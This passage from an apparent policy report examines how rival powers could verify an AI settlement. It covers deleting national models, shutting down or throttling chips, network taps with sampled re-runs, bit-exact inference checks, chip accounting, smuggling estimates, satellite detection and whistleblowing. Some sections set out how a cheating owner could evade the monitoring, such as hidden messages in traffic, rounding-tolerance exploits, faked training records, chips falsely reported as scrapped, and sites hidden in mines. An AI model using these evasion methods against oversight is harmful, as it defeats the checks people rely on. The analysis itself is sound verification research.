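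The thief might also be the other party to the settlement. If power A has secretly stolen power B's model, and each power erases only the systems it built, A will be the only one left with a national system. The agreement should therefore require each power to declare and delete every covered model it possesses, whoever trained it. B could not easily check that A had done so, because B may not know about the theft.

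Theft also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a discovered copy. If inspectors find B's model on a server in a third country, either B or a thief may have hidden it there. A rival that had stolen the model could also plant it to incriminate B, which is another reason to be wary of automatic penalties. Owners could put a slightly different hidden mark in each authorised copy, which would help investigators trace a recovered file to the copy it came from, but would not show whether the owner had helped someone take it.

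As a partial remedy, each side could report known and suspected thefts, without penalty, before the settlement takes effect. Governments would be reluctant, since a report reveals where their security failed and perhaps how they discovered the theft. But unexplained copies would look less suspicious if their owner had reported the theft beforehand. Each power could honestly promise only to erase every copy it knows of and not to run any others. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips to check that no other copies were running.

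## Decommissioning declared chips and checking that training has ended

Because inspectors cannot rule out a hidden copy of the weights, a settlement would have to rely mainly on controlling chips. The parties could handle each declared chip in roughly four ways.

| What the owner does | Can it reverse this? | Main cost | What an inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys the chip | No, it needs a new one | The chip's full value | A serial number, then scrap |
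| Stores it switched off | Yes, perhaps within days | Lost use while the chip ages | Seals, camera footage, a power meter near zero |
| Cuts its fast links to other chips | Yes, by reconnecting them | No large training runs | Missing cables, or switches at a low setting |
| Restricts it to approved work | Yes, if it can defeat the controls | Monitoring equipment or new chips | Records and test results, not the work itself |

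### Destroying or storing chips

Destroying the chips gives the most certainty but is the most expensive option. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The joint successor needs chips too, so the powers would probably have to buy replacements for much of what they destroyed. An owner might hand over chips that had already failed and keep the working ones, so inspectors should test a random sample just before destruction.

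Storage is cheaper and almost as easy to check. Inspectors unplug the racks, seal them, watch them with cameras and read the power meter, without needing to know anything about the owner's software. If an H100 loses its value evenly over five years, it loses about $6,000 of its value for each year in storage.

The owner could start again quickly. A million H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days, and an owner that had kept its old weights could run them immediately. A broken seal would alert the other side but leave it very little time to respond. Storing the chips far from any suitable power supply and cooling would give more warning.

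Article V of the draft treaty against superintelligence would gather every cluster of more than 16 H100e into monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The drafters think governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but moving the small clusters could take longer because it may require building new space. They also considered staged deadlines of 10 days for data centres above 100,000 H100e and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would give inspectors time to expand their work, but it would also give states longer to hide chips.

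Under Article VII, if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a complete shutdown as the last resort that stays reliable when other monitoring leaves doubt, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. But of the eight proposals it compares, only the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would gather the chips together. Five would limit the speed of links, four include kill switches for the chips, and three would have inspectors re-run some of the declared work.

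### Cutting links and restricting chips to approved work

Chips that have lost only some of their fast links can still run the joint successor, unlike chips in storage. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps a hundred chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Special networking equipment would have a physical switch with two speed settings, for example 1 megabit a second and the usual 400 gigabits, so an inspector could see which was in use.

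In ordinary training, chips exchange results after each step. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, sending these results over a single link takes 20 seconds at 400 gigabits a second and 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

Some newer training methods need far less communication. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained on separate groups of chips that exchanged results only once every 30 steps, compressed about 146-fold. Training a trillion-weight model this way, with ten-second steps, would be about 10 times slower than normal over 80-megabit links and about 700 times slower over 1-megabit links. This is a rough extrapolation, because Covenant-72B used only 20 groups of chips and a large data centre would have many more. Still, the limit probably has to be very low, and inspectors may need to lower it further as methods improve.

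Slow links between pods do little to stop an owner from running an old national model, because even a two-terabyte model fits easily in a single pod. A pod too small to hold that model would also be too small to hold a joint successor of the same size.

Restricting chips to approved work could prevent both training and the use of old models. One approach is licensing, in which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives signed permission from the verifier. Another is to seal each server in a tamper-proof enclosure that blocks banned work. The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead proposes new chips that can run models but not train them. Some companies already sell chips specialised for running models. These would probably be inefficient at the main stage of training, but a determined state might use them for it anyway.

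For dismantlement, chip controls would have to block all weights except the joint successor's, because a chip that can run any model would run an old national system just as easily.

### What inspectors have to establish about running chips

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four subgoals:

- 1A: the owner described its declared work accurately.
- 1B: that work follows the rules.
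- 2A: the known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- 2B: the owner has no undeclared clusters.

Three of their six layers of checks are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. They designed each layer to cover all four subgoals by itself, so that a cheat would have to defeat several layers at once.

Cankaya's system overview describes how taps and re-running could work together:

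1. Taps copy the traffic on the data centre's cables and calculate hashes of it. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the owner stores the traffic itself.
2. The owner supplies a list stating which task each stretch of traffic belongs to.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner must produce the data behind them. The owner cannot substitute other data, because the hash would no longer match.
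4. Computers in a sealed room re-run the task and compare the result with the record.
5. Only an answer in an agreed format, such as pass or fail, leaves the room.

The owner commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check, and its confidential data never leaves the site. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

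A joint successor would make these checks easier than most proposals assume. Cankaya's hardest case is an owner secretly using an approved model for a banned purpose, and under a pause inspectors may also have to tell training apart from ordinary use. After dismantlement, though, most declared chips should be running one known model, so inspectors could re-run each sampled task with the successor's weights and investigate anything that didn't match, whether it came from training or from an old national system. Both powers would already have access to those weights, so the sealed room would mainly protect users' data. Scientific computing on the same chips and any further training of the successor would need separate rules.

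### Building taps that both sides trust

Neither power is likely to trust a chip that the other made. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* by splitting the light in optical cables. A splitter has no electronics and gives each side its own copy of the signal. The owner can therefore recalculate every hash sent to the verifier and confirm that nothing else is sent with it.

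An owner could also hide messages in network traffic, using fields whose values are normally arbitrary or small variations in timing. Their device replaces the arbitrary values with random numbers that both sides generate together and evens out the timing. It is designed for sites with 100,000 or more AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

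These taps cover only the links between a cluster and the outside world. They do not directly prevent secret work inside the cluster, but they make it hard to send the results out over the network. Taps on the links between servers would reveal more, but they would have to handle far more traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about them, including whether the light signals would need amplifying after they are split and how quickly factories could make the equipment.

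### How many tasks inspectors need to check

Inspectors can re-run only a small part of the work. If they check a random share *s* of all tasks, and *n* of the tasks are forbidden, the probability that they catch at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

| Share checked | 10 forbidden tasks | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
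| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Cankaya and colleagues do the same calculation from the verifier's side. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. A data centre that handles more traffic doesn't need more checks to detect the same percentage of false records, but that percentage then amounts to more forbidden work.

Sampling works particularly well for detecting training, because a large run has many steps. Suppose a banned run has 100,000 steps and the owner disguises each one as a separate approved task. Checking one task in 10,000 would expose the run with a probability above 99.99%. Sampling is much less likely to catch occasional use of an old national model. If the owner asked the model ten important questions, checking one task in 1,000 would have a 99% chance of missing them all.

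Re-running tasks at these rates is practical. If the sealed room has 1% of the data centre's computing power and works at a tenth of the efficiency because it uses different hardware, it could still re-run 0.1% of the tasks.

A mismatch can occur without cheating, since a stray particle can flip a bit and checking software can have faults. If inspectors re-ran 10,000 tasks a day, and one honest task in a million produced a mismatch, they would see a false alarm about every three months. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier start by asking for clarification, then move to closer inspection, a temporary shutdown and finally partial penalties.

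### Why re-running a task can give a different answer

AI chips round their results to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the chip adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip's design, the software, and the batch size (how many requests the chip is handling at once).

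If honest results vary slightly, inspectors have to accept any answer that is close enough. A cheater could exploit that tolerance by encoding messages in small variations of the output, or by doing extra work alongside a declared task and blaming the discrepancy on rounding.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is not random. The experiments tested inference, which means running a finished model, using two standard software packages and several families of open models, including Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. With the same type of chip, software, settings and batch size, the results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical chips. The only exceptions were certain compressed models, whose software let parallel calculations add to a total in whatever order they finished.

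An owner would therefore need to record only one extra changing number, the batch size, for each pass through the model. Inspectors could then demand an exact match. An earlier solution forced the software to give the same answer at every batch size, which slowed the software by about 20%. DeepSeek has since reported much smaller slowdowns with its own software.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every bit that four types of Nvidia chip will produce. Most of the tests covered individual parts of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, but one covered a complete pass through all 36 of its layers. With such a program, a verifier doesn't have to own or trust the chips it is checking.

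However, the program may be too slow for routine use. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip this way takes about 10,000 times as much computing power as using the real one. At that rate, a sealed room with 1% of the data centre's computing power could check only one task in a million. Inspectors might do better to re-run most samples on real chips and use the program to check that those chips behave properly.

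These results are for running models, and exact comparison is harder for training. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is difficult to deploy where developers have optimised training for speed, and the techniques that make training reproducible can raise its cost. The paper proposes instead re-running selected parts of the training and comparing the gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, while allowing for normal variation. This restores some of the tolerance that bit-exact checking removes. A settlement that ended national training would need such comparisons mainly for the successor's own training and for any small runs the settlement still allowed.

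Fake training records can also pass inspection. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to check both that a record is reproducible and that the owner could not practically have made it without doing the training. Rules that set the starting weights and the order of the data at random help prevent such fakes, but experiments on these rules have been limited.

### Accounting for unrecorded work

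Re-running samples can show that recorded work is genuine, but it cannot reveal work that the owner left out of the records. For that, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the time the chips were running with the time the declared work should have taken:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. A thousand H100s running for a hundred days provide 2.4 million chip-hours. If the declared work comes to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and good software reaches 40% utilisation, the work would take about 1.9 million chip-hours. The owner then has to account for the remaining hours, nearly half a million.

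The weak point is the utilisation figure, which ranges from below 1% to about 90% depending on the workload, hardware and software. An owner whose software achieves 40% could hide a quarter of its computing by persuading inspectors that 30% is the best possible.

Power meters reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the energy a chip uses per operation varies, so a large amount of efficient computing can draw the same power as a small amount of inefficient computing. The paper proposes measuring how far each unknown quantity can vary, then assuming the values that would allow the most hidden work. This gives an upper limit on the hidden work rather than an estimate. Meters give clearer evidence about chips in storage, which should draw no power.

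Patterns in power and network use can also suggest what kind of work a chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software trained on these patterns has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an owner who disguises training as other work.

### Security features inside the chips

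Chips could also report their own activity. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then keep a signed log of every task. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have released or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used one in a pilot test with Anthropic.

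Baker and colleagues think these features could eventually leave the smallest margin for error, because they monitor the work directly, so verifiers need not infer it from outside. Present versions are probably not secure enough for use between rival states. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such security technologies from Intel and AMD during 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in finished chips, so a serious flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. A verifier would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be in the rival's country.

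### What is ready now

Physical measures are ready now. Inspectors can count chips, seal racks, install cameras, remove cables and confirm that the power is off. MIRI thinks in-person inspections could begin almost immediately once governments grant access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms for readiness, also lists cloud providers' billing records and coarse power monitoring as usable today.

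Taps at the edge of a data centre and re-running computations in a sealed room need engineering and testing, but not new AI chips. Cankaya's proposal, still a working draft, aims for a system that inspectors could install within weeks or months using existing parts. The system depends on continuous physical security. The technical methods also need substantial research, and Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the specific problems they list were receiving little or no work. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on one leading design, a tiny fraction of the cost of the chips it would monitor.

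Taps on individual AI chips and tamper-proof counters of their operations require new or redesigned hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such counters, and that enough of the new chips would be in use about 4 years after that. The total is about five and a half to eight years. AI may since have shortened the design work, but companies would still have to make and install millions of chips. The treaty's drafters think adding security to existing chips could take only one to two years if governments are already tracking those chips.

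The powers could settle sooner if they were willing to leave most of their chips off at first. They could switch off every declared chip, then restart some in small pods with slow links and use those only to run the joint successor, while inspectors re-ran samples of the work. More chips could return to use as the checks proved reliable. The powers would lose several years of computing, and both governments would face strong pressure to restart chips before the checks were ready.

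## Estimating how many chips remain undeclared

Controls on declared chips do nothing about chips that inspectors have never seen. To estimate how many of those exist, a verifier can compare what factories have made with what inspectors have found:

unexplained remainder = chips made − chips found − chips worn out or scrapped

The remainder is a small difference between large numbers, so modest errors can swamp it. Suppose factories made 20 million chips, give or take 2%. Inspectors have found 19 million, give or take 0.5%, and owners have scrapped 600,000, give or take 30%. The remainder is 400,000. If the three errors are independent, the combined error is

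√(400,000² + 95,000² + 180,000²) ≈ 450,000

The true figure could then be zero or twice the estimate. Halving the error in the production figure would reduce the total error to about 285,000, while halving the error in the count of chips found would barely change it. Matching serial numbers is better still, because it gives a list of which chips are missing.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, includes a small real example. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation, such as chips still in a warehouse.

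The accounts should cover the whole world. An account for China alone depends on import figures, which smuggling makes inaccurate. A worldwide account would count a chip that disappeared from Malaysia as missing even if nobody knew where it went.

### Factory, sales and scrap records

Production is probably the easiest part to check because so few companies are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Each finished chip needs a known number of memory units, so a verifier can check the packaging records against the memory makers' deliveries. If the two don't match, some chips may be unrecorded.

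Chips made in China are harder for the United States to count. Huawei designs them and SMIC manufactures them, and American inspectors would have to reconstruct years of output from records that Chinese companies control. A factory could have recorded working chips as rejects, for example. Inspectors stationed in the factory could prevent this only for chips made after they arrived.

Sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, using public information, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, further work could trace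 many of these, leaving roughly a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Supporters of Plan A expect governments to do much better. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan assumes that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare. Governments could demand confidential sales records and inspect the buildings, so this is plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed it by counting.

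The parties also have to agree on what they are counting. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the US think tank CSIS, projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips. The two totals may be compatible, because many of China's chips are less powerful than an H100, but a verifier who mixed up the units could wrongly conclude that millions of chips were missing. Declarations should therefore list the number of each model of chip as well as the total computing power.

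Another check compares the declared chips with the compute that known AI services need. If the services need more than the declared chips could supply, some chips must be undeclared. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that China has obtained, and a companion article estimates how much compute the country needs to train and serve its models. A covert project would escape this check because it has no public customers.

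The easiest way to hide working chips is to report them as scrapped. A participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* believed that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, but gave no source. If half of all chips fail within five years, and the failure rate is constant, about 13% fail each year, or 2.6 million from a stock of 20 million. If the true rate were 10%, only 2 million would fail, and an owner who claimed the higher rate could hide 600,000 working chips. Inspectors should therefore accept a chip as scrapped only when they have seen it and checked its serial number. They cannot do that for chips discarded before the agreement, but these should be fairly few because most of the world's AI chips are new.

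### Power, heat and satellite images

A verifier can also look for the buildings. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the server and cooling roughly doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts. A hidden site with 100,000 of them would draw

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

An undeclared data center that used about 1.2 terawatt-hours over a year of continuous operation would consume more electricity than 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that energy would leave the building as heat. But it would be only about one part in 8,000 of China's electricity generation, so national statistics would not reveal it. Inspectors would need records from individual power lines and substations, which a government can withhold.

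Owners could instead divide the same 100,000 chips among smaller sites. The table's information on cooling equipment and its counts of data centres come from *How to Catch a GPU*, which cites a 2023 estimate for the counts. That estimate was probably too low even then, because it left out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

| Chips per site | Sites | Power per site | Typical cooling | Known data centres of similar size or larger |
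|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 14 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.4 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 140 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Cooling makes a large site conspicuous. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual enough to attract attention, since only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container and can be cooled by the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

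Joshua Clymer, a researcher who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, found a similar pattern. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in the test sample and missed all four below that size. With so few small sites tested, 10 megawatts is a rough guide to what open research can detect, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Scher and Thiergart point out that satellite photographs show a building's exterior but probably not whether the computers inside are used for AI. Infrared images may help find data centres, since constant computing and cooling can keep a building within a narrow temperature range all day. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures but must enter the country's airspace, with or without permission.

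Electricity records have a similar weakness. AI sites tend to draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. An owner could therefore claim that a 140-megawatt AI site is a mine, and inspectors would have to go inside to check.

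None of these methods detects chips that are switched off. They also work best when a state can use them without its rival's help. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI compute.

### Hidden buildings and inspections

An owner who expects satellite surveillance will try to conceal its data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could support training on 100,000 H100e, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect its construction, which would need a large marine operation. Finding it afterwards would be much harder, although maintenance visits might give it away. Its heat would be visible only in very shallow or calm water.

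The paper describes other hiding places as more practical. Builders could put chips in a mine, pass the work off as ordinary excavation and generate power off the grid. They could also use an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no notice. These sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but their construction is much harder to spot. Scher and Thiergart mention existing methods for detecting underground construction, which would help with mines but not with industrial buildings. For either kind of site, a verifier could use old satellite images to check how it was built and supplied.

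*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. At these sizes, a verifier would probably have a list of suspicious buildings and need the right to inspect them at short notice.

The length of that list depends heavily on the size of the sites the verifier wants to find. If a screening method wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, checking 1,325 large data centres would produce about 13 false alarms, which inspectors could visit in a few weeks, and checking 30,000 smaller ones would produce 300. A 100-chip site uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business. There are millions of such businesses, so screening them all would produce tens of thousands of false alarms.

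Spreading chips across many sites also creates risks for the owner. If each of 1,000 sites had a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. A single site would yield only 100 chips, but it would be evidence of a violation, and its purchase records might lead to other sites. Each site also needs staff, any of whom could reveal it.

Scattered chips are also worse for training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. The article also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many to enlist secretly. These figures are reassuring about the training of new models, but they don't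 rule out using scattered chips to run existing weights.

Inspections can also miss violations. In one case from Epoch AI's study, a broker known as William arranged a $120 million order of restricted chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The study leaves out diversions known to have failed, so the visit apparently did not stop this one. However, the staff were there to check the installation, while treaty inspectors would also check whether the owner was allowed to have the chips.

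### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggling offers some evidence of how many chips can escape official controls. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, links the incentive to smuggle to Chinese developers' reliance on foreign chips. Only two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling, totaling tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024.

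In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points.

| | Chips leaving legal channels | Chips on sale in China |
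|---|---|---|
| Starting evidence | Alleged cases totalling about 282,000 H100e | 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year |
| Main correction | Journalists and prosecutors detected 10% to 80% of the trade | 57% to 96% of the trade passes through such sellers |
| Median result | 530,000 H100e | 700,000 H100e |
| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

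The detection rate matters most for the first estimate. If the alleged cases were all true, the total would be about 350,000 H100e if they made up 80% of the trade and 2.8 million if they made up 10%. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% is based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

The alleged cases are also uncertain. Two of them, Megaspeed and a group accused of diverting servers made by the US company Supermicro, account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. US prosecutors say the Supermicro group sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but their indictment explicitly mentions only $510 million worth reaching China. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming between half and all of the servers arrived. It treats the Megaspeed case, which rests on news reports, as weaker evidence.

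Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a possible value from each and taking a weighted average. This produces a narrower range than either estimate alone, which is justified only if the two estimates' errors are largely independent. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true range may be somewhat wider.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS researchers estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. But the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

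### Chips that China could hide from a deal

Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden. Selling them is legal in China, and many may be in well-known data centres whose owners would declare them under a settlement, especially if it included an amnesty. A hidden project could also use chips that China made itself or bought legally. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips got past export controls is therefore not an estimate of how many would be missing from a declaration.

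The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates the second quantity, assuming that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts a competent diversion effort one year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Astral Codex Ten's figure of 1.5% for chips that the two governments fail to locate is slightly above this range, so it is a pessimistic case.

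| | Epoch AI | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Chips brought into China despite US export controls | Chips China could keep out of a deal |
| Date | Through the end of 2025 | Start of a future deal |
| Range | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e | 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute |
| Basis | Indictments and news reports | A model of a hypothetical effort |

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly ten times as many as at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's range would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. A reader who quoted the estimate gave its median as 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the total. If all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate stayed hidden until 2029, they would be 0.33% of the world's compute. If a settlement came much sooner, before the legal stock had grown, they would be close to 3% of the world's compute,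 twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range.

The assumption about American competence probably affects the estimate most. Under the imperfect controls of 2024 and 2025, smugglers moved about 3% of the world's compute into China, four times the project's median share. Some of the difference comes from assuming tighter controls, which the United States may not achieve. Friedman criticises Plan A for assuming the political change it needs, and notes that Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3% to 15%. The same objection applies to the estimate, which depends on the plan being carried out well.

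The one-year head start probably matters less. If world compute roughly doubles each year, as it does in the scenario, just over half of all chips reach their first owners in the final year before the deal. A two-year start would let China try to divert chips from nearly four-fifths of the total, which is only about one and a half times as many as with a one-year start. A longer start would help more if it let China build hidden sites before anyone was watching for them.

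The United States might strongly suspect a violation well before it had the required "unambiguous evidence." If it were willing to demand inspections on suspicion alone, China could safely hide fewer chips.

The 1.5 million figure also covers only the diversion of the chips and does not account for later detection, as a member of the AI Futures Project pointed out in reply to the reader. China would still have to house, power and staff the hidden chips without being discovered. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.5 million H100s would need 2.1 gigawatts, the output of about two large nuclear reactors, though newer chips would use less power for the same computing.

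A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion of *AI 2040* thought it more than 70% likely that spies would uncover a covert project, and doubted that China or the United States would attempt one. The critic also gave a five-year figure for chip life, which suggests that a hidden stock would shrink. If half the chips failed every five years and China could not replace them, 1.5 million H100e would fall to 375,000 after ten years. Chips kept switched off should last longer, so a power that only wanted a reserve in case the settlement collapsed would lose fewer.

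## Insiders, inspectors and AI systems as sources of evidence

A drive in a safe uses no power and gives off no heat, but people have to copy the weights onto it and guard it. At least one senior official probably knows where it is, and using the model takes more people. Three of the six layers of checks described by Baker and colleagues (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence) rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group, so they work less well when the group is small.

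### How many people would know

Published staff lists give a rough idea of how many people it takes to develop a model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

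A covert project after dismantlement could be much smaller, because it would start with a finished model. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one reports it within *t* years is 1 − 0.999^(*nt*).

| People who know | What they might be doing | Within one year | Within ten years |
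|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keeping a copy on a drive | 0.5% | 5% |
| 20 | Running it on a few dozen chips | 2% | 18% |
| 287 | Developing a model, with GPT-4's listed staff | 25% | 94% |
| 1,254 | Developing a model, with Gemini's listed staff | 71% | Over 99.9% |

The reporting rate is invented, and the first two group sizes are guesses. A state that chose its people for loyalty could make the rate much lower. But whatever the true rate, insiders are much more likely to expose a project that trains new models than one that only stores an old copy.

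AI is taking over more of the engineering and research involved in building AI, which would shrink these groups. Baker and colleagues expect this to weaken evidence from staff. They think some people would still be needed, such as the project's leaders, the workers who build and maintain its data centres, and the staff who oversee the AI. But a hidden national system could do much of the other work, so the power that kept the best model might need the fewest people to use it.

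### Protected whistleblowing

A government that is cheating can watch its employees' screens and read their messages, so reporting through an anonymous website may not be safe. Baker and colleagues suggest in-person visits. The state would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured, and all visits would last the same length of time so that nobody outside could tell who had reported something. Employees would read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work and say whether they are accurate. An employee who had never heard of a hidden model might still notice that the declaration left out a backup server.

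*Article X*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, would protect whistleblowers among suppliers and contractors as well as employees. It would ban retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented reporting, and require countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Existing law can be narrower. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a missing drive might not clearly qualify. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends also protecting anyone who reports a suspected breach of the law. That would cover violations of a settlement if each power wrote the settlement's terms into national law.

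*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% worked for the organisation they exposed, and at least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases, and four whistleblowers received death threats. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

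Some findings are less encouraging for a settlement. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years, which is a long time in AI. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their own organisation, which in a secret state project could mean telling the people who run it. The sample contains only people who came forward, mostly in the United States, so it cannot show how often insiders keep quiet.

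Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblowing would work against a determined state, which can hide the project from everyone in the programme, staff it with loyal people, or threaten their families. They conclude that whistleblower systems can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, because they expect governments to sign a strict agreement only when many people, including some insiders, are already worried about AI. Their view seems plausible for a project to build something more dangerous, but an official guarding an old model as insurance against the other side's cheating might feel morally obliged to stay silent.

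### Interviews and tracking researchers

Interviews can also yield evidence from people who don't mean to reveal anything, for example when two colleagues give different accounts of the same month. Baker and colleagues list people who might know about an undeclared data centre, including builders, security guards, chip and electricity suppliers, and finance and legal staff. The most useful people to interview about a hidden copy of the weights would probably be the engineers and administrators who could download them before the settlement. Their memories may be the best remaining record if nobody kept a full log of copies.

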